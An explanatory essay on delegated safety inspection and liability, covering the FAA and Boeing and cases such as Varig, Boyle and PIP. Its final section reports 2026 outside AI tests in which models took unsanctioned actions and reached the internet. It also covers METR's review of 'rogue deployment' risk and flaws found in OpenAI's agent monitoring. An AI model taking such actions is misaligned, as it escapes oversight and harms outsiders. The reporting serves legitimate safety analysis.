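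The FAA still issues the certificate for the whole design. It can take back a delegated plan, suspend a unit's powers or end the authorisation. It also keeps certain decisions, such as whether to exempt an aircraft from a rule. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office supervising it had a few dozen staff. Courts largely protect the government from claims over what it chooses to spot-check, so the consequences the FAA faces for a poor choice are mostly political.

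The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group that represents the agency within the company. Its members have separate duties, but Boeing controls their pay and promotion.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at certain angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed this way, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

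The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing's unit. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's Inspector General. Meanwhile, Boeing had increased the amount MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not.

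Investigators for the House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. At least four members of Boeing's ODA unit knew about this, but none told the FAA, and the rules did not clearly require them to.

Pressure may help explain such silences. In a company survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the unit members who replied said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey covered Boeing's whole unit, not just the MAX, and someone who feels pressure may still refuse to sign. But a system that relies on employees to speak up against their employer is unreliable if more than a quarter of them worry about reporting pressure.

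Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. The group approved manuals and training that did not mention MCAS. The two technical pilots were dealing with the FAA on Boeing's behalf, so this deception could have happened without any delegation.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in MCAS and correct it within seconds, and FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. The pilots who crashed faced several alarms at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed. An FAA engineer applying the same guidance might well have approved Boeing's analysis.

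The FAA made its own error after the first crash. In December 2018, its staff estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond to the fault. It now had both the information it needed and the authority to ground the MAX, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve new members of these units and give each member an adviser. Boeing also reorganised its unit's management. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect unit members' pay and chances of being laid off.

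### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. CBS News reported that 177 people were on board, and eight of them suffered minor injuries.

Four bolts should have held the plug in place. Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it, and somebody then closed it without putting the bolts back. Michigan Public (2025) reported that any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, and that investigators never found out who closed the plug.

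Boeing allowed only certain technicians to open or close door plugs, and none of them was at work when somebody closed this one. Nobody had made the required record of its removal either, so no quality inspector checked it, according to *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA. Boeing's hold point for this job depended on workers creating that record, so even excellent inspectors would not have kept the aircraft from leaving the factory without its bolts.

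The NTSB's final report in 2025 found that the probable cause of the Alaska Airlines door plug blowout was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It listed the FAA's inadequate oversight and audits as contributing factors, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report*. The FAA had already seen repeated problems with Boeing's records and its handling of parts but had not dealt with them effectively, according to Airport Industry-News' *Boeing oversight failures cited in Alaska Airlines 737 door plug blowout*.

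Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, called the FAA the "absolute last barrier of defense" and asked where it had been, according to Fox Business' *NTSB blames Boeing, FAA in terrifying Alaska Airlines door blowout*. Boeing said it regretted the accident and was working to improve safety and quality.

In October 2024, the Transportation Department's Inspector General had similarly reported that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective, partly because the agency had no good way to tell whether a fault was new or one Boeing had supposedly corrected. The FAA accepted all 16 of his recommendations.

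Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and had put auditing paperwork ahead of inspecting work. After the blowout, the FAA sent more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks of its production processes in a six-week audit. Boeing had been making aircraft under those processes for years, so the new inspectors were probably finding old problems.

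The FAA also capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The cap was still in force in mid-2025, according to Particle News' *NTSB finds manufacturing and oversight failures behind Alaska Airlines door plug blowout*, and the agency raised it to 42 that October. The cap gave Boeing a stronger reason to improve than another written finding would have, because the company receives most of an aircraft's price on delivery. A cap also gives a factory more time to do each job properly.

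### Whether delegation was to blame

Delegation can hardly explain the door plug failure. The FAA took back the job of signing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so in 2023 the agency itself certified the Alaska aircraft as safe to fly. By that stage, cabin panels cover the plug, so an FAA inspector walking through the cabin would have seen a normal wall.

Boeing's own inspectors, rather than its ODA unit, should have checked the door plug during assembly. Every manufacturer relies on its own staff for most inspections, whether or not a regulator delegates anything to it. The FAA contributed to the failure by supervising this ordinary quality system poorly. FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* lists stronger surveillance of manufacturing among the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA.

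The case against delegation is stronger for the 737 MAX. An international team of regulators that reviewed its certification in 2019 thought FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a closer examination. Delegating the plans made the specialists less likely to learn enough to do so. The members of Boeing's unit who knew of the simulator result could have told them, but they worked for Boeing.

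Defenders of delegation reply that the FAA could not do the work itself. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that dismantling it could harm safety. Boeing's engineers also know their own aircraft better than any outsider could.

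This is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but it does not show that the FAA had to delegate so much. Most of an airliner's parts are familiar, and the agency could leave those to the company while reviewing for itself any new system that can move the controls without the pilot's input. Reviewing one such system thoroughly might take a handful of specialists rather than 10,000 people.

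Delegation also contributes to the FAA's shortage of knowledge. An engineer who spends ten years auditing other people's findings gets little practice at making them, and a young specialist who wants to work on new designs has more reason to join Boeing than the FAA. The international team questioned whether the FAA office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers. If the agency delegated more work each time it lacked expertise, it would gradually lose the ability to judge the company's decisions.

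More staff alone would not have been enough. House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled several of the agency's specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. Those specialists had the knowledge and had done the work, but their superiors accepted what they had refused, as happened at Lockland.

Delegation therefore probably contributed to the MAX crashes by keeping FAA specialists away from a system that had become much more dangerous during development. But even if the FAA had done every review itself, it could still have approved the aircraft if Boeing had given it incomplete information or if FAA managers had been unwilling to support their specialists.

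### Boeing signs again

The FAA withdrew Boeing's power to sign airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, the latter because of production faults. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years but still did not let the company sign certificates for either aircraft (AviationPros, *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*).

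That September, the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million for hundreds of violations around the time of the blowout. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had evidently judged the aircraft correctly, but still faced the kind of pressure that unit members had described in 2016.

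Two weeks later, the FAA (2025) announced that from 29 September Boeing could sign certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch more of the production process, where they would be more likely to catch something like an unrecorded door removal.

On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could sign off on all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. It said inspections had found similar production quality in the weeks when Boeing signed and the weeks when the FAA did. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) described the improvement in factory quality that led to the decision as crucial to Boeing's plans to increase production.

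Alternating between Boeing's unit and the FAA was a sensible test, like the rotation that revealed how differently state and federal examiners rated the same banks. If Boeing's unit had been lenient, it should have reported fewer faults than the FAA did. However, the announcement included no figures, and Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the results. They had a strong reason to be strict while the company was trying to regain its authority, and less reason once it had succeeded. The FAA could keep checking by doing the signing itself for a few randomly chosen weeks each year.

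Such a comparison would still miss faults that neither side could see in a finished aircraft. The FAA says it will keep inspecting important assembly work and monitoring Boeing's safety culture, including whether employees feel able to report problems. If faster production leads workers to skip records again, inspectors on the factory floor are more likely to notice than the person who signs the certificate.

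## Who is liable when inspected work fails

A person injured by a faulty aircraft or implant may want to sue the inspector who passed it as well as the company that made it. American courts reject most claims against government inspectors, and the government's approval of a design sometimes protects the maker too. Private inspectors have less protection, and courts in different countries disagree about what such inspectors owe to people who did not hire them.

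### Spot-checks by government inspectors

In July 1973, a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 that the Brazilian airline Varig was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the aircraft, but smoke and toxic gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. Safety rules required waste bins that could contain a fire. The airline and many of the victims' families claimed that the bin for used towels broke these rules, and that the FAA's predecessor had been negligent in approving the 707's design in 1958.

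The US Supreme Court decided their case, United States v. Varig Airlines, together with one about a small air taxi that caught fire and crashed near Las Vegas in 1968. In the air taxi case, a trial judge had found that the fuel line to the cabin heater broke FAA rules and that the agency had been negligent in approving it. The records did not show that anyone had inspected either the bin or the heater for the government.

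Both groups sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim damages for the negligence of federal employees much as they could from a private employer. The act excludes claims over any "discretionary function", meaning a decision left to officials' judgement, even if they judge badly. Chief Justice Burger (1984) wrote for a unanimous court that this exclusion protected both the FAA's decision to rely on spot-checks and individual employees' choices about what to check.

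Burger's main justification was that an agency has to ration its staff. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers, while one manufacturer expected to submit about 300,000 drawings and changes for a single new wide-body aircraft. Congress had left the FAA to decide how to use those engineers, and did not want judges to second-guess such decisions in suits for damages. Burger added that the manufacturer and the operator had the duty to meet the safety rules, and that the agency's duty was to promote air safety, "not to insure it".

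Rice (1985) complained that *United States v. Varig* had further confused the law on negligent federal inspection. It was unclear, for instance, whether agencies were protected from liability even when they ignored their own rules, and the government soon argued that such agencies were protected.

### Rules an official must follow

In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a dose of oral polio vaccine. The disease left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family settled with the manufacturer, Lederle Laboratories, and sued the government for licensing the vaccine and approving the release of the batch.

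In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that the discretionary function exclusion covered everything its regulators did. The Court set out a two-part test. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed exactly what the official had to do, the exclusion does not apply. If the official had a choice, the exclusion applies only if that kind of choice involves public policy, such as how to weigh safety against cost.

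Under the licensing rules, the agency had to receive the manufacturer's test data, examine the vaccine and determine that it met the standards. The family could therefore sue if officials had issued the licence without the data. If officials had made the determination but got it wrong, the family could sue only if the officials had been applying a purely scientific standard rather than making a policy judgement. The justices left that question to the trial court.

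The regulations did not require the agency to test each batch before release. But the family alleged that the agency had adopted a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed, and that its staff had knowingly released a bad one. If that was true, the staff had no discretion for the law to protect. The decision let the case continue but did not establish that anyone had been negligent.

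Berkovitz lets an injured person hold an agency to its own rules, but it may also discourage agencies from writing strict ones. An agency can be sued for missing a batch if it has promised to test every one, but probably not if it has said it will choose which batches to test. A cautious government lawyer might therefore prefer "may inspect" to "must inspect", even where the stricter rule would be safer.

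Government supervisors do not lose this protection just because they work inside a company. In United States v. Gaubert (1991), a shareholder sued over federal regulators' involvement in the day-to-day business of a failing Texas savings bank. The Supreme Court held that routine management decisions could also be discretionary, and that when the rules gave an official a choice, courts should presume the official was pursuing policy.

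### When approval protects the maker

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived the impact when his helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach in 1983, but he could not get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the helicopter's manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and because other equipment obstructed its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

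The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) that makers of military equipment have a defence against claims over defective designs. The maker must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that the maker warned the government of any dangers known to the maker but not to the government. The Court sent the case back because the appeals court might have decided factual questions that belonged to the jury.

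Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, based the defence on the same exclusion that had protected the FAA. Choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and a jury that made Sikorsky pay would be second-guessing that choice. Contractors would also raise their prices to cover the risk, so the government would end up paying. Scalia thought it made little sense to protect the government when it built a helicopter itself but not when it ordered one.

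The requirement to warn exists because companies would otherwise have a reason to conceal known dangers, since disclosure might lose them the contract and concealment would not lose them the defence. Under the rule in Boyle, a company loses the defence if it conceals a known danger, but is protected if it discloses the danger and the government decides to go ahead.

But the rule covers only dangers the maker already knows about. A company that runs an extra test and finds a crack has to report it and may lose the order, but would have had nothing to report if it had skipped the test. The defence therefore encourages makers to disclose faults but gives them no reason to look for them.

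The defence applies only if the specifications show that an official considered the feature in question. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government then has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens, so the order does not create the defence.

Justice William Brennan, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, doubted that the rule would ensure even this. He thought a "rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice the defect might be enough to satisfy it. He noted that Congress had considered several bills to protect contractors and passed none. He also argued that the defence could cover a lift in a government building as well as weapons, even if the fault was obvious, provided the contractor had missed it.

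Brennan also questioned the argument about cost, because liability is supposed to make companies prevent an injury when prevention is cheaper than the harm. The jury in Boyle's case valued his life at $725,000. If a better hatch would have saved one such life and added $300,000 to the price of the whole fleet, the government would have been better off paying the higher price. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately, arguing that Congress was better placed than judges to weigh such matters.

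### A crash with nobody to sue

Brennan imagined Boyle's helicopter crashing on a beach where children were playing. Suppose it does because a link in the tail rotor controls was too weak. The manufacturer designed the link and sent the Navy detailed drawings. A Navy engineer studied them and approved the design because a heavier link would have reduced the helicopter's range. Her instructions let her choose which of the manufacturer's calculations to recheck, and she did not recheck the one for metal fatigue, which was wrong. The factory made the link exactly as drawn, and nobody knew it was likely to crack.

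An injured child's parents sue the manufacturer, which meets all three conditions of the Boyle defence. They then sue the government. Choosing the design and deciding which calculations to recheck were both matters of policy, so the discretionary function exclusion probably defeats that claim as well. The family may recover nothing in court, although both the manufacturer and the Navy could have caught the error. The armed services can pay some accident claims without a lawsuit.

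Small changes to the facts would change the result. In the table, "can proceed" means only that the family would get the chance to prove negligence.

| Change to the facts | Claim against the manufacturer | Claim against the government |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably barred | Probably barred |
| The manufacturer had seen a link crack in a test and told nobody | Can proceed | Probably barred |
| The factory used a weaker metal than the drawing specified | Can proceed | Probably barred |
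| A rule required a fatigue test before approval, and the engineer skipped it | May still be barred | Can proceed |

The two doctrines are harder to defend together than separately. Protecting the FAA was justified on the assumption that the manufacturer remained responsible for safety, while protecting the manufacturer of a military helicopter is justified on the assumption that the government made the important decision. Here the family loses under both doctrines. At nuclear weapons plants, by contrast, there is still money to pay the victims of a nuclear accident because the government promises to cover the contractor's liability.

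### Contractors that ignore their instructions

The Supreme Court limited contractors' protection from liability in April 2026, in a case about a bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016, an Afghan man working there for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries, and sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber.

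The Army had interviewed and screened the bomber, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and approved him for work anyway. But its rules required Fluor to escort him whenever he left his work site. An Army investigation concluded that Fluor had failed to escort him and that he had made the bomb with tools Fluor let him borrow, which he did not need for his job.

Lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combat operations, but six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). They held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what it is being sued for. The Army had approved the man, but it had not authorised Fluor to leave him unsupervised. Under this reasoning, a producer should not expect an inspector's approval of one part of its work to excuse what it does elsewhere.

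### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. To sell implants in Europe, it needed a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private company that checks medical devices under European law. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which audited PIP's quality system. PIP knew in advance when the auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone before they arrived.

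French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt. Women who had received the implants then sued TÜV in national courts. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* analyses these cases. One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked the German courts for €40,000, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

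The German judges asked the EU's highest court what European law required. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017), in *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case involving breast implants*, replied that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the company's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all steps necessary to meet its obligations.

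The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the devices. That matters because patients had no contract with TÜV, whose client was PIP. But the court left each country to decide when a notified body that failed in its duties must compensate patients.

National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients. In France, an appeals court had cleared TÜV in 2015, but the highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women, and disputes over compensation continued.

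Allowing such claims gives the certifier a reason to inspect more thoroughly than its client would like. But the certifier may have to pay for most of the harm because the company that committed the fraud has no money left. European rules for medical devices have since made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, so a notified body can no longer rely only on visits the manufacturer expects.

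### The Prestige oil spill

In November 2002, a storm damaged the tanker Prestige off north-west Spain. The ship broke in two six days later and spilled tens of thousands of tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which polluted the Spanish and French coasts. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had certified the ship. ABS is a classification society, a private body that surveys ships against its own technical rules. Shipowners pay for the surveys because insurers and many ports won't accept a ship without a certificate.

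An international treaty limited the shipowner's liability to about €23 million, far less than the cost of the spill. Spain sued ABS in New York, claiming that ABS had recklessly certified an unsafe ship. The trial judge ruled in 2010 that ABS owed Spain no duty that could support the claim. An appeals court upheld the result in 2012 because it found too little evidence of recklessness, even if such a duty existed. It did not decide whether a classification society owes such a duty to a country whose coast its client pollutes.

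American judges have been wary of making classification societies insure the ships they inspect. In 1993, the same appeals court rejected a claim by the owner of a cruise ship that had sunk after ABS certified it. The court noted that ABS had charged $85,000, while the owner wanted $264 million. It also thought the owner, who controls the ship every day, should remain responsible for keeping it seaworthy.

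French courts were stricter in the case of the Erika, a tanker that sank off Brittany in 1999. In 2012, France's highest court upheld the criminal conviction of the ship's Italian classification society, RINA, and held it liable to victims of the spill for recklessness. Courts disagree partly about whom the inspection is for. Victims of a spill have a stronger claim when the law requires the certificate for the public's protection than when the certificate exists only to help the shipowner get insurance.

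### What nobody has decided about AI

No known ruling, including any in California's suit against OpenAI, decides whether an outside evaluation reduces an AI developer's liability or whether an evaluator must compensate people harmed by a model it examined. In an ordinary American negligence suit, a favourable evaluation would probably count as evidence that the developer took care, but it would not be conclusive.

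Recent statutes resolve only small parts of these questions. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not give them immunity for doing so. An early version of SB 813, a separate California bill, would have given developers certified by approved private bodies a defence in some injury suits, but the bill did not become law in 2025. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company from certain state penalties if it discovers its own violation through testing. This gives the company a reason to look for problems, which the Boyle defence does not, but it does not stop an injured person from suing under other laws.

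In the European Union, new product liability rules apply to software sold from December 2026. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless, and the rules do not list passing an outside audit as a defence.

The Boyle defence seems unlikely to help most AI developers. A government that buys a model already on the market is much like the official who orders a stock helicopter. Even for a custom model, an agency probably could not approve reasonably precise specifications when the developer itself cannot fully predict how the model will behave. Testing a finished model is also different from approving its design.

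Varig and Berkovitz suggest that government staff who test AI models would probably be protected if they could choose their own tests and chose badly. But if a statute required a particular test before release and they skipped it, the government might have to face a suit.

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo could not use that protection, because the Federal Tort Claims Act's exclusions apply only to claims against the government. In many states, someone who agrees to provide a safety service to one person can be liable if they do it carelessly and others are physically injured as a result. The families in the Varig case relied on a version of this rule. An AI evaluator could reply, as a classification society would, that the producer kept control and that the evaluator's fee was too small to cover liability for a large accident. METR could say that it received no fee. It is unclear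 which argument a court would accept.

An evaluator's contract with a developer might settle which of them pays, for example if the developer promises to cover the evaluator's legal costs. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have published leave this unclear. Such a contract would not normally stop an injured outsider from suing either of them.

An evaluator's report could also become evidence against the developer. A company that released a model after receiving a written warning would struggle to convince a jury that it didn't know about the danger. Developers might therefore prefer to hear serious concerns in a meeting, but a contract could require the evaluator to put them in writing.

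## What happened when outsiders tested AI systems in 2026

In 2026, some outsiders tested a developer's model on computers they had set up themselves. Others worked inside the company, where they could read its code and records and sometimes question its staff. The tests on outside computers led to several accidents that summer, and the work inside companies led to arguments about what evaluators could see and publish.

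### Accidents during outside tests

Developers ask outside testers to find out how well a new model could break into computer networks. The tester typically builds a practice network and hides a piece of text in it for the model to retrieve. To keep the test from harming anybody, the developer supplies classifiers, which are programs that detect and block hacking attempts, and the tester separates the practice network from real computers. But classifiers also conceal what the model could do without them, so some tests run with them switched off, leaving only the tester's safeguards in place.

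This reverses the usual roles, because the evaluator is doing the dangerous work and the developer is the outsider who could check whether it is safe.

Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers, ran tests of this kind on OpenAI's models. The test environment should have had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left one open. In one test, the target's invented name also happened to match a real website, which the test then affected. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026), and reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own tests with Irregular. Meta and Google also made disclosures.

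OpenAI attributed the failure to the misconfigured environment and stressed that it had not involved a sophisticated escape. Nothing in its account suggests that OpenAI was monitoring the tests itself. Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards, began an audit and is writing a paper on how to contain such tests. OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the tester's settings, but Irregular's repairs are consistent with that explanation.

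Because several developers used the same environment, one mistake could affect all of them. The American armed services accepted a similar risk when they agreed to rely on one another's inspectors. Separate testers would have been less likely to fail all at once, but more environments would have meant more chances to make a mistake. Sharing also let Irregular warn every developer involved once it had found the problem.

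In 122 test runs, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recorded 19 actions by models that it had not sanctioned. AISI had set up the practice networks, switched off the classifiers and deliberately connected the models to the internet so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It told the models which networks they could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone, but it did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI identified this omission as a possible cause of the unsanctioned actions.

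The tests began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual transfers of data, and its staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery. Two of the 19 actions involved an OpenAI model, and the other 17 involved models from another developer.

In both cases, the testers found the problem and told OpenAI. OpenAI attributed the accidents to a combination of test settings and more capable models, and pointed out that the tests did not reflect how it ordinarily releases its models. That is a fair point about the risk to customers, but OpenAI also said it would review how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees their scope and handles requests to weaken safeguards or allow internet access. A developer has to make those decisions before a test starts, so OpenAI was in effect accepting that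 it was partly responsible for keeping tests safe. OpenAI said the review would also cover isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test and how to report an incident.

The two accidents need different remedies. A hold point before testing, to check Irregular's environment for an internet connection, could have prevented the first accident. That check would not have helped AISI, which wanted the connection. AISI needed clearer limits on how the models could use the connection, and monitoring that raised the alarm sooner.

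It is also unclear who should be accountable to outsiders, such as the owner of the affected website. The test environment was at fault, but the developer had supplied the model, and both parties wanted to know what the model could do with weaker safeguards.

### California sues OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

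No court has tested these claims yet. The figure of 80 is as hard to interpret as a factory's count of defects. The state has sued the developer, which is usually held responsible for a failure no matter who else was checking.

### METR's review of four developers

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, along with confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI.

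METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies decided which of their confidential information it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all four. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

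The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on some of its earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes two important concessions. Any company could withdraw without public disclosure until it had approved the release of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had taken part and dropped out. The companies could also remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

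METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The New York Fed's examiners faced a similar problem when they thought they needed a bank's goodwill to get information, although they had legal powers that METR lacks.

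METR stands by its conclusions, and its reasons for omitting weak claims are sound, but outsiders can't easily judge how the omissions affected the public report. METR chose not to rank the developers, though a bank supervisor who wanted to know which of four banks had the worst controls would expect a review to include that.

### Days and weeks inside the companies

In a separate exercise that spring, one of METR's staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found several new weaknesses in its monitoring and security systems, according to METR.

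METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and that they worked on company devices that never left the building.

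The researchers found new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. An evaluator that leaves before repairs are complete has to rely on the company's account of them. The researchers also assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so some of their findings may have quickly gone out of date.

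OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. CNA reported that the evaluators expected more openness in future. The full report could matter in California's lawsuit because it described specific weaknesses to OpenAI in writing.

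The investigation that followed the attack on Hugging Face was much shorter. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit initially had two days on site at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, Mother Jones reported. If all three attended throughout, they spent a combined 18 working days there.

They had far more material than three people could read in that time, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

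Using AI to investigate AI also risks a shared blind spot, because analysing agents that resemble the ones under investigation may misread the same evidence. The researchers could have reduced that risk by reading a random sample of the records themselves and comparing their conclusions with the agents', but this would have taken time from the six days they had.

### Checking a company's own safety case

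METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. It compares the company's public argument with confidential evidence and says whether the conclusion follows.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high.

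METR later updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It released both versions of the review together, with an appendix explaining how they differed (METR, 2026), so readers could see both the original criticism and METR's view of the proposed corrections. Publishing only the updated review would have made Anthropic's original report look better than it was.

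A review of the next risk report caused more controversy. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. METR had analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so outsiders had both financial and safety reasons to care how fast it was progressing.

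Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He acknowledged that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's findings, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

McCandlish's second reason is somewhat persuasive even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because Anthropic had been calling for the industry to slow down. But the withheld details would help outsiders judge whether METR's estimate was right. For now, they have to trust METR's estimate of the increase and Anthropic's claim that secrecy is necessary.

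McCandlish described this review as separate from the evaluators Anthropic had promised to admit in September, so it does not show how well that newer arrangement works.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's agreements

On 12 September, Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, took such promises to mean employee-like access. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord's wording is looser, since an auditor can be independent without employee-like access.

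Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's investment need not all go to Accenture as fees, although The American Conservative had described $1 billion as Anthropic's payment to Accenture.

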